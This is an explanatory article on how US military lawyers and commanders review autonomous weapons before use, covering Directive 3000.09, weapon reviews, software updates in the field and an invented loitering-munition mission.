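# Legal and command scrutiny of an autonomous weapon before it is used

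## The lawyer, the commander and the weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Navy has had one since the 1970s, a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship. Before US forces use such a weapon, the commander who would order the attack and the commander's lawyer examine the plan. They ask whether the weapon suits the mission, what could go wrong, how far they can limit errors, and what they will do if the weapon behaves in a way nobody predicted. They have to do most of this work before launch, because there may be nobody watching when the weapon picks its target.

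### Who advises and who decides

A staff judge advocate is the senior military lawyer on a US commander's staff. The office handles courts-martial, contracts and claims, and it also advises on operations. This advice covers the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which is the set of international rules on how the parties to a war may use force. It also covers the rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when and how the troops may use force, which can be stricter than the law. When the staff plans an attack, the lawyer reads the plan, questions the intelligence and operations officers, and tells the commander whether the attack is lawful as planned, lawful with changes, or unlawful.

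The commander then decides whether to attack, since legal advice is not an order. A commander may reject a lawful attack because the risks outweigh the likely gain. A commander may also go ahead against the advice, but anyone who later investigates the attack will consider that the commander was warned. The lawyer still advises and the commander still decides when the weapon is autonomous. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide to robotics for military lawyers, argued that the commander remains legally, and at times criminally, responsible for the proper use of such weapons even as operators become less involved in individual decisions.

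In the US Army, the staff judge advocate is usually the lawyer at a division or higher headquarters. A brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, has a brigade judge advocate, who does the same work with a smaller office. Both lawyers face the same questions about an autonomous weapon, though the brigade's lawyer will often have less time and fewer engineers to call.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. They advise on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol and how to train the armed forces in these rules. The United States is not a party to the Protocol. It has objected to many of the Protocol's provisions but has not expressed dissent from Article 82, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical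 Edge*, an article by two Army officers. This silence is weaker than a treaty commitment, but the difference matters little in practice because US commanders have lawyers on their staffs anyway. The duty is also modest, since it does not oblige the commander to follow the advice or require the lawyer to understand software.

American policy adds further duties. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must also use these weapons consistently with their design, testing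 and approval, and with the training their operators received. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update the directive.

That last duty gives the lawyer a second standard to apply, because an attack might be lawful in the abstract and still use the weapon in a way nobody tested. Other lawyers will already have conducted a weapon review, the legal examination of a new or modified weapon before it reaches the troops, but the staff judge advocate has to judge a specific attack at a given place and time.

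### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition applies whether or not the weapon uses artificial intelligence, however sophisticated it is, and whether its targets are people or objects. A fielded example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, detects the signal of a hostile radar and attacks the source. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* observed in 2016 that no human operator has designated the particular radar the Harpy strikes, so most definitions would plausibly cover it.

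A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Within that limit, it may track and identify potential targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in the last stage of flight. The AIM-120, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, works this way when a pilot fires it at a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The missile homes in without further help, but a person chose the aircraft it attacks.

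Whether a use counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a particular model of tank. Suppose a scout reports four tanks at a crossroads and an operator sends a homing munition against those four. The use is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only those tanks will be in the sensor's view when it switches on. If the operator instead sends the same munition up a valley to look for any tank of that model, the use is autonomous because the munition selects the target.

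Human-supervised weapons, which the department calls operator-supervised, are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets by themselves but are designed to let an operator end an engagement, including after a failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, the Navy gun mentioned above, is one example. The Congressional Research Service explained that the system may fire without human involvement when a missile approaches too fast for a person to respond. The crew can shut the gun down, but cannot approve each target in those seconds. The value of this supervision depends on whether the operator has time to stop the weapon.

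Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the American definition as an example of the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. They argue that it is too wide because it covers missiles that home on radars, missile interceptors and even landmines. (The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 excludes mines separately.) In 2017 Britain's defence ministry used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent. This allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not mean to develop any. It has since softened the definition.

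The United States has also changed its wording, though less than it may appear. The 2023 edition of the directive replaced the 2012 edition's "human operator" with "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

The breadth of the American definition is a problem for a treaty negotiator, because a ban on everything it covers would include weapons that navies have used for fifty years. It is less of a problem for the staff judge advocate, because classifying a weapon as autonomous does not make it unlawful. The lawyer learns from the classification that nobody will confirm the individual target after launch, so the plan has to provide whatever a person confirming the target would have provided.

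### Why "levels of autonomy" mislead

Engineers and officials often describe autonomy in levels. Letendre describes a 2011 Pentagon roadmap that had four. At the lowest level, a human operator makes every decision. At the second, the operator delegates functions to the machine, and at the third, the operator supervises what the machine initiates. At the highest, the machine receives goals from people and turns them into tasks on its own. Such a scale suggests that every weapon has a single level of autonomy.

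A system's level of autonomy can change during a single flight. A drone might take off and navigate by itself, ask its operator for consent before it strikes, and have a setting that allows it to strike without consent if the radio link fails. The label "human delegated" would fit most of the flight, but not the few seconds in which the drone strikes without consent, which matter most to the people on the ground. Letendre notes more generally that autonomy varies with the subsystem, the type of mission and the stage of the mission. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy altogether, but the Pentagon had not done so by 2020.

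The Congressional Research Service offered a more useful description, based on two quantities. Target specificity is how narrowly people have defined the target by place, time and description when they activate the weapon. Execution flexibility is how much the weapon may then do on its own. A cruise missile aimed at one building has very high target specificity even if it chooses its own route. Both quantities can change from one mission to the next, so a weapon has a range of possible autonomy until someone activates it with specific instructions. South Korea's gun towers on the border with the North, for example, were capable of firing autonomously, but as deployed at the time of the report they needed human consent. One Pentagon scoring model that Letendre describes rates a machine by what it could do alone, so a lawyer who saw only a tower's score could not tell whether it needed human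 consent to fire.

The phrase "human in the loop" has a similar weakness, because it can describe a person who approves a strike or one who only monitors it. Bloomberg's June 2026 report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The same report described revised targeting doctrine, approved that April, which envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

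The Department of Defense counts a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when it decides who must approve the weapon before development and fielding. At the point of use, the lawyer also needs to know which mode the weapon will be in during each phase of the mission, what would make it change mode, and whether a person or the software makes the change. Letendre's questions for engineers include how the level of autonomy will vary in the expected operation and what the maximum level will be.

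### The rules on attack

Most of the lawyer's advice about an attack is based on three rules of the law of armed conflict. The United States accepts these rules as binding, although it has not joined the Protocol that sets them out in detail.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An enemy tank is a military objective, but a farmer's truck becomes one only if the enemy uses it for military purposes.

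Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law sets no ratio of harm to advantage, and the judgement depends on what the commander could reasonably know beforehand.

Precautions in attack are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

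Letendre stresses that people, not machines, have to assess and apply the laws of war. With a rifle or a guided bomb, a person usually makes this assessment shortly before the weapon strikes. With an autonomous weapon that searches for most of an hour, the commander makes it at launch, and it has to remain valid for as long as the weapon is in the air.

### Three groups of questions, and an invented mission

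The lawyer's questions fall into three groups. The first group is about suitability. The lawyer compares the mission with the weapon's intended use, which covers the targets, place, time, conditions and tactics for which the department tested and approved it. A weapon that did well against tanks in open desert may be a poor choice for a town.

Questions of prevention concern wrong strikes, which are engagements of a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack or could not lawfully attack. Some wrong strikes are expected errors, which fall within the rate that testing predicted for the conditions. Others have causes that the tests may have missed. The Department of Defense lists many such causes, including operator mistakes, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The 2023 edition of the department's Directive 3000.09 calls for reducing unintended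 engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and states that this does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging targets. The directive puts no number on "acceptable", so someone has to judge it for each mission.

The lawyer will want to know who would notice unexpected behaviour once the weapon is in use, how quickly, and whether that person could stop the weapons already in the air. Unexpected behaviour is anything the weapon does that the tests and the mission plan did not predict, whether or not a part has failed. The Department of Defense requires its AI systems to be designed so that people can disengage or deactivate one that shows unintended behaviour. If a weapon destroys a civilian truck, people will not be able to tell from the wreck alone whether this was an expected error or the first sign of something worse. The difference matters beyond a single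 weapon because, as the Congressional Research Service warned, every weapon of a type may run the same software and fail in the same way at the same time.

The following mission and its numbers are invented to illustrate these questions. A brigade wants to release 20 loitering munitions for 40 minutes to find and strike enemy tanks. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it, so it can strike only once. In tests, the system recognised 90% of the tanks and mistook 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. The staff is considering two areas, and the system would examine each vehicle in the chosen area once.

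| Invented mission | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 12 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles | 200 | 800 |

The munitions will search for a type of target, and nobody in the brigade has picked out a particular formation of tanks. That makes the munitions autonomous under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09. They are also human-supervised if an operator can call one off in time. Only the tanks, not the civilian vehicles, are military objectives. The test results are the same for both areas, but the munitions would encounter very different traffic in each.

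## Legal review before fielding, and what it leaves open

By the time the brigade plans to release its 20 loitering munitions, the weapon should already have passed one review, and perhaps two. In the weapon review, military lawyers examine whether the law bans the weapon or restricts how troops may use it. In the senior review, which applies only to some autonomous weapons, high Pentagon officials decide whether to approve it under Directive 3000.09. Neither review replaces the commander's decision about whether to use the munitions on a particular day. A staff officer who tells the commander that "the weapon is approved" could mean either review.

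| Approval | Who gives it | When | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon review | An authorised military attorney | Before fielding, and again after a substantial modification | Whether the law bans the weapon or restricts its use |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Before formal development, and again before fielding | Whether design, testing and controls meet the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 |
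| Decision to use | The commander, with the staff judge advocate's advice | Before each mission | Whether this attack is lawful and worth its risks |

### The weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol. Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that the Pentagon also sees no such duty in customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and regard as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, wrote in its 2006 guide to weapon reviews that the duty arguably applies to every state.

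Army Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough take a middle position in their Lieber Institute article on reviews at the tactical edge. They accept that most lawyers do not regard Article 36 as customary law. But states have promised to respect the law of armed conflict and not to use unlawful weapons, and McKee and Colclough think a state can hardly keep those promises without checking the weapons it buys.

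The disagreement has had little effect on American practice, because the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. But it does affect how secure that practice is, because a defense secretary can shorten or rearrange a review based on policy, whereas a party to the Protocol would still have to comply with Article 36.

McKee and Colclough describe the rules that put the policy into effect. Directive 2311.01, on the department's law of war programme, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires the weapons the department buys to comply with domestic law, treaties and the law of armed conflict, and requires an authorised attorney to conduct the review. Army Regulation 27-53 applies the policy to the Army, where the National Security Law Division does most of the review work for the Judge Advocate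 General, the Army's senior lawyer. The lawyers are supposed to start during research and development, and they must finish before the weapon reaches the troops.

The reviewing attorney answers three questions from the department's Law of War Manual. The first is whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injury that serves no military purpose. A traditional example is a shell filled with glass splinters, which surgeons struggle to find. The second is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, so that nobody could aim it at a military target. For example, in the Second World War Japan released bomb-carrying balloons that drifted across the Pacific on the wind, and it could not choose what they would hit in North America. The third is whether the law specifically prohibits that type of weapon, as it does biological weapons and lasers designed to blind.

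The brigade's loitering munition would probably pass legal review. If it carries an ordinary explosive warhead, it raises no special issue of suffering. In tests, it distinguished most tanks from most civilian vehicles, so troops can direct it at military targets in at least some settings. No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as a class.

### What a pass leaves open

All three answers would be the same for Area A and for Area B, which has only two tanks and four times as many civilian vehicles. The Manual's questions concern the weapon itself, and whether it suits a particular mission is a separate inquiry. A weapon can avoid being classed as "inherently indiscriminate" if troops could use it lawfully in an empty desert, so the commander learns almost nothing from that finding about using it on a road full of trucks. The attorney in the Pentagon also cannot judge whether a particular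 attack would be proportionate, because the attorney does not know how much the brigade would gain by destroying the two tanks at that time.

The review can still help the staff judge advocate, who should read past its conclusion. Once a weapon clears the three questions, the attorneys also assess restrictions on its use and evaluate the concept of employment, the plan for how troops will fight with it. They may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement to keep that use lawful. These parts of the review contain the assumptions the favourable opinion depends on, and the brigade can compare those assumptions with its own plan.

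The lawyer should check how the review describes the target, because if the attorney assumed "tanks", the review may not cover tracked recovery vehicles or self-propelled guns. The lawyer should also check what terrain, weather and civilian traffic the attorney assumed, and any limits on area and flight time, since the brigade wants its munitions in the air for 40 minutes. If the attorney relied on an operator who could call off an attack, and the brigade expects the enemy to jam the radio link, the brigade would be using the weapon under conditions the attorney never considered. The lawyer should also find out which enemy tricks the attorney knew about and which software version the testers used, because without a version number nobody can be sure that the munition on the launcher is the one the attorney reviewed.

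If the review does not address one of these points, the brigade should not take that as permission. The staff judge advocate can ask the office that wrote the review. If there is no time for an answer, the commander needs to know that the review leaves the point open.

### The senior review

Unlike the weapon review, which also applies to rifles and bombs, the senior review is specific to autonomy. Under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs another approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment taking the place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

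Section 4 of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists what these officials must verify. Before development, they check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must be designed to finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intends or, if it cannot, to break off or ask an operator for further input. The officials also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing.

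Before fielding, the officials look for evidence that the weapon, its training and its controls work as planned. They need a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's environment, data or use that could contribute to failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Many weapons never go through this process, because the directive exempts four kinds of use:

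- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- human-supervised weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects and not people as targets;
- human-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming their electronics.

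The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use the weapon. A Phalanx gun is exempt when it protects its ship from missiles, but it would not be if it were mounted on a truck and sent to hunt enemy vehicles. The brigade's munitions are not exempt either, even with a supervising operator, because they search for tanks in an attack. Combatant commanders must ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. A unit that unlocked a free-search mode on a semi-autonomous munition would need this approval even if it left the warhead unchanged.

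In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who would otherwise conduct it. The waiver covers Section 4 and the paragraph that requires the approvals, but not the separate paragraph that requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews. A commander who receives a weapon under such a waiver should therefore still be able to ask for the lawyers' opinion.

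It is unclear how often the department has used these procedures. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had met the conditions that trigger a review, or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch reported that when civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The U.S. Congress provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers.

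If a weapon arrives without a senior approval, the staff judge advocate cannot tell from that alone whether it is exempt, whether someone waived the review, or whether someone forgot it. The 2023 edition makes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsible for guidance that requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, so there should be a record of an exemption, an approval or a waiver. The lawyer should ask for that record and, if it is an approval, check its scope as well as the signatures.

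### An update with no public text

The 2023 edition may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already. On 5 June 2026 the White House issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. Searches in November 2026 found no public text of an update and no report that the department had issued one.

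The department may still have met its deadline. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, and the public learned of it only when Bloomberg obtained the document. The 2023 edition of the directive is the latest one publicly available, and everything said here about the senior review is based on it. A military lawyer can ask the Pentagon which edition is in force and should record the answer in the advice, particularly if the text will now change every year.

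A letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) gives some signs of what an update might contain. Writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, he quoted its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its interest in adapting commercial and open-source AI. He feared that a rushed rewrite would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by closing their bases or airspace to US forces. He argued that an adversary who understood this would have a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. Gallego had not seen the text he was warning about, so his letter cannot show that the department has weakened anything.

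Others are more concerned with the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating them. CSIS would go further and treat the targeting software itself as a weapon system, from fusing sensor data to choosing what to strike and when. The 2023 edition applies only to weapons. Under the CSIS proposal, a program that picks targets for ordinary artillery could need the kind of scrutiny that a loitering munition gets now.

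No update can change the law of armed conflict, and the weapon review is based on other directives. In January Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. With fewer limits in the contracts, more depends on the lawyers who decide what counts as lawful, and the review may involve more work.

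### Tires on tanks

Both reviews examine a weapon as it was on a certain date, but the enemy can change what the weapon encounters, and engineers can change the weapon in response. Participants in a May 2025 military law symposium worked through an example that McKee and Colclough use to test the American system. In the example, an enemy puts tires on its tanks, and friendly sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military targets. Engineers could retrain the recognition software on pictures of tanks with tires and send out an update within hours. The officers ask when such a change requires a new legal review but do not answer the question.

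Under the Army's existing test, if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original opinion no longer holds and the National Security Law Division must conduct a new review. The tires seem to change neither, since the munition still attacks enemy tanks with the same warhead.

But retraining can also change how the software classifies vehicles that have nothing to do with the enemy's trick. Software that has learned to associate stacked tires with tanks might start to classify a farm trailer carrying tires, or a truck on its way to a scrapyard, as a tank. The weapon's anticipated effects would then have changed, because it would endanger different people. Nobody can tell from a description of the update whether this has happened, so the lawyer cannot say whether the old opinion still applies until someone has tested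 the new software on civilian vehicles as well as on tanks.

The senior review has a different test. Under the 2023 edition, a modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Retraining against the tires changes the algorithm and responds to a new countermeasure. Whether the difference is substantial enough depends on how broadly the officials wrote their approval. The update probably stays within an approval to attack tanks under improvised camouflage, but it may fall outside one that covers only the recognition of uncovered tanks.

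It would be odd to treat every retraining as a new weapon, because the same directive evidently allows for changes in the field. It requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. It also requires appropriate testing after any change that follows the initial operational tests, with simulations and other automated tools where feasible, to make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. An update may therefore need new tests even if it needs no new legal opinion.

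Two variations on the invented mission show when a change to the munition might reasonably require a new weapon review. Suppose engineers retrain the munition to recognise tanks with tires, and new tests show that it mistakes no more civilian vehicles for tanks than before. The existing review can reasonably stand, provided the lawyer records the new version and the test result. If the engineers also train it to attack the fuel trucks that supply the tanks, it needs a new weapon review, and very likely new senior approvals, because fuel trucks are a new kind of target and closely resemble civilian traffic.

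Engineers who have no time to retrain the software might instead lower the score a vehicle must reach to be classified as a tank. The target list stays the same, but the munition will now attack vehicles that are less certain to be tanks, including civilian ones. A lawyer who asked only whether anyone had retrained the system would miss this change. It deserves the same treatment as a substantial modification because it can affect whom the weapon kills.

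### Moving the review closer to the front

McKee and Colclough think the Army's centralised process is a single point of failure that cannot keep up with such changes. They suggest that unit lawyers conduct preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. For example, a brigade judge advocate could draft a review while troops are still experimenting with a weapon, and leave the final review to the National Security Law Division once the Army buys it. During named combat operations, the Army could delegate more approvals to lower levels.

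Another proposal would give some categories of review to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of operations. In one version, the central office would review the basic system and staff in the theatre would review modifications to it. The Army would need a stricter definition of a substantial modification for this to work. The remaining proposal would keep reviews in the National Security Law Division but create a board there that could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, perhaps with AI tools to sort the queue.

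Meier argues more strongly for delegation. Ukraine has operated more than 300 drone models, and its soldiers keep modifying them to carry different munitions. He considers it unrealistic to send each such change to the Pentagon. He also warns that if units gain more freedom to buy drones while the review process stays the same, new weapons could reach the battlefield without any review. The Pentagon is moving toward giving units more of that freedom. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched in September 2026, is meant to bring purchasing decisions closer to frontline units and let combatant commanders choose their own mix of autonomous systems.

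Review by brigade lawyers still carries risks. Lawyers in different brigades may reach different answers about the same software, which is why Meier wants the central reviewers to assist them. A brigade's lawyer has fewer engineers to consult and probably no laboratory, and works for the commander who wants the weapon quickly. If that lawyer first approves the modification and then advises on the attack, one person, who may be tired, performs two checks that separate offices used to handle. Once each theatre maintains its own version of the software, test results for one version may be of little use in judging another.

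Gallego's worry about manipulation applies especially to the tire case. The enemy decides what its tanks look like, so it has some control over the pictures used to train the software. If it notices that the munitions have begun to find tanks with tires, it can put tires on civilian trucks and wait for the Americans to destroy them. Each fast update counters the enemy's last trick but may make the next one possible. A reviewer outside the brigade might notice this.

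The most promising proposal looks to be a central review of the basic system combined with theatre reviews of modifications. It would work best if the central lawyers settled in advance which changes the theatre may approve and which tests it must repeat for each. For the loitering munition, they might permit retraining on new appearances of approved targets if the error rate on a fixed set of civilian vehicles does not rise. They would still decide on new target types and lower recognition scores themselves. The theatre lawyer could then use test data to decide in an afternoon whether a retrained version was permitted, and the central office would receive a copy of the result.

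### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has already begun to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons, which the military uses to protect its bases and other domestic sites from unauthorised drones. Under a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should generally complete a required review of such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the department's components should share the reviews they complete. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the department's announcement. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes.)

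The memo also requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's front office. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

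Hegseth's memo on counter-drone systems requires officials to use another service or agency's documentation if it has already cleared a configuration, a use or a test result, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not change the rules on operating counter-drone systems or authorise anyone to break the law.

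In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated the 5th. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it drops references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal support for the Pentagon's programmes on unmanned systems and help coordinate a fielding review. Components now send completed legal reviews to the Office of the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser, which puts a lawyer from the body charged with accelerating these weapons between the reviewers and the general counsel. Officials are to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes.

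The memo does not apply to the brigade's loitering munitions, but it shows what faster review could look like elsewhere. Some counter-drone weapons are autonomous, and those that defend a manned base under an operator's supervision may be exempt from the senior review. For weapons that are exempt, the legal review is one of the main independent checks left before fielding, and it now has a 10-day target.

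Ten days may be enough if the tests are complete. A competent lawyer can answer the Manual's three questions about a net, a jammer or a small interceptor in much less time. Testing usually takes longer than legal analysis, but the 10 days start only when the lawyer has the necessary information. A lawyer without test results for the intended conditions can therefore say that the period has not begun, which gives the lawyer some protection. Much then depends on who decides what is "necessary", and a lawyer who insists on more data can expect the requester to call it a delay.

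Counting delay as a risk is fair in principle, because a base that waits for its defences may lose people to a drone. But a reviewer who refuses approval has to explain the refusal to a task force that wants the weapon fielded, while the announced rules require no comparable report from a reviewer who approves too easily. A cautious lawyer can partly correct this imbalance by also putting the risks of approval in writing, so that the commander sees them alongside the risks of delay.

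Reusing an approval at several bases saves time only if someone monitors each base and notices when conditions have changed. An interceptor that is safe over a desert range may drop debris on houses when a base near a city adopts it, so officials should not assume that the two sites are the same "use". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Of the 10 officials surveyed, all of whom were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, from more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 projects were at an early stage.

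If the brigade keeps the old software for the tank mission, its munitions may fly past tanks covered in tires, and American soldiers may have to face those tanks later. If it installs an untested update, the munitions may find the tanks but also strike civilian trucks that the old version would have ignored. The staff judge advocate should explain both possibilities to the commander and first ask the engineers for the new version's error rate on civilian vehicles. Without that rate, the lawyer can advise using the reviewed version or another weapon, but has little basis for telling the commander that the earlier approval covers the update.

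## Whether the weapon suits the mission

Even if the brigade keeps the software version that the Pentagon's lawyers reviewed, and the approval clearly covers its loitering munitions, the staff judge advocate still has to find out whether the munitions suit this mission. That depends on what the Pentagon tested them for and what they will encounter in the area the commander chooses.

### Intended use

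The department tests and approves a weapon for an intended use, which is narrower than what the weapon can physically do. The brigade's munition can circle over a town as easily as over a desert, and its warhead can destroy a bus as well as a tank.

A unit may also want to use a weapon in a way that falls outside its intended use. For example, testers may have flown a munition over open country in daylight, while the brigade wants to send it to the edge of a town at dusk. If nobody has measured how often its infrared camera mistakes a delivery van with a hot engine for a tank, this mission is outside the intended use, even if an operations officer correctly says that the camera makes the munition capable of it.

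The lawyer can list side by side what the munition can do, what the department tested and approved, and what the plan requires. The staff needs to change any part of the plan that goes beyond the tests and the approval, unless new evidence supports it. If the documents do not describe the intended use at all, the brigade should wait until the office that approved the weapon supplies a description.

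### Seven questions about the plan

The comparison is easier if the lawyer breaks it into seven questions and asks them in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier answers. For example, the staff has to fix the area and the time before anyone can count the civilian vehicles in danger. Each question has an answer that should put the plan on hold until the staff revises the plan.

The lawyer starts with the target. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships usually meet this test by their nature. Other objects meet it only because of their location, purpose or use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee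 of the Red Cross, gives the examples of a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A civilian truck that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective only while it does so. An autonomous weapon keeps the same description of its target from launch to strike, so it suits targets whose status will not change in between. The plan should not go ahead if it names "trucks carrying troops" and nobody will check what a truck is carrying when the munition dives.

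Autonomous weapons recognise a target such as a tank by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of vehicle. The lawyer needs to know what else in the area fits the profile. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect a type of enemy submarine, but fleeing civilians could easily trigger one designed to detect utility trucks the enemy has repurposed. A munition that recognises tanks reliably may still mistake other objects for them. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a munition that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If nobody can tell the commander which objects other than tanks might trigger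 a strike, the plan should stop. The ICRC regards a launch without that knowledge as an indiscriminate attack.

The lawyer then compares the search area with the ground where the testers flew the munitions. Woods, buildings and weather change what a sensor picks up, and the area also determines which vehicles the munitions will encounter. The staff should first draw a boundary around ground it has examined and for which it has test results. Naming the whole brigade sector is not acceptable.

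The length of the search matters because the staff's information gets older while the munitions fly. If a curfew ends 20 minutes after launch, the staff's count of civilian vehicles is reliable for only the first half of a 40-minute search. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches a grid of 100 square miles for 24 hours, during which a tank could easily leave an empty field and drive through a city. The plan should not go ahead if the munitions can stay active longer than the staff can vouch for its information.

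The plan should estimate who and what else will be in the area, including civilians on foot near likely targets, civilian vehicles, wounded enemy soldiers and friendly troops. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee. For instance, an explosion beside a substation might cut the power to a hospital. The plan should not go ahead without an estimate, because the commander would be unable to judge the expected civilian harm.

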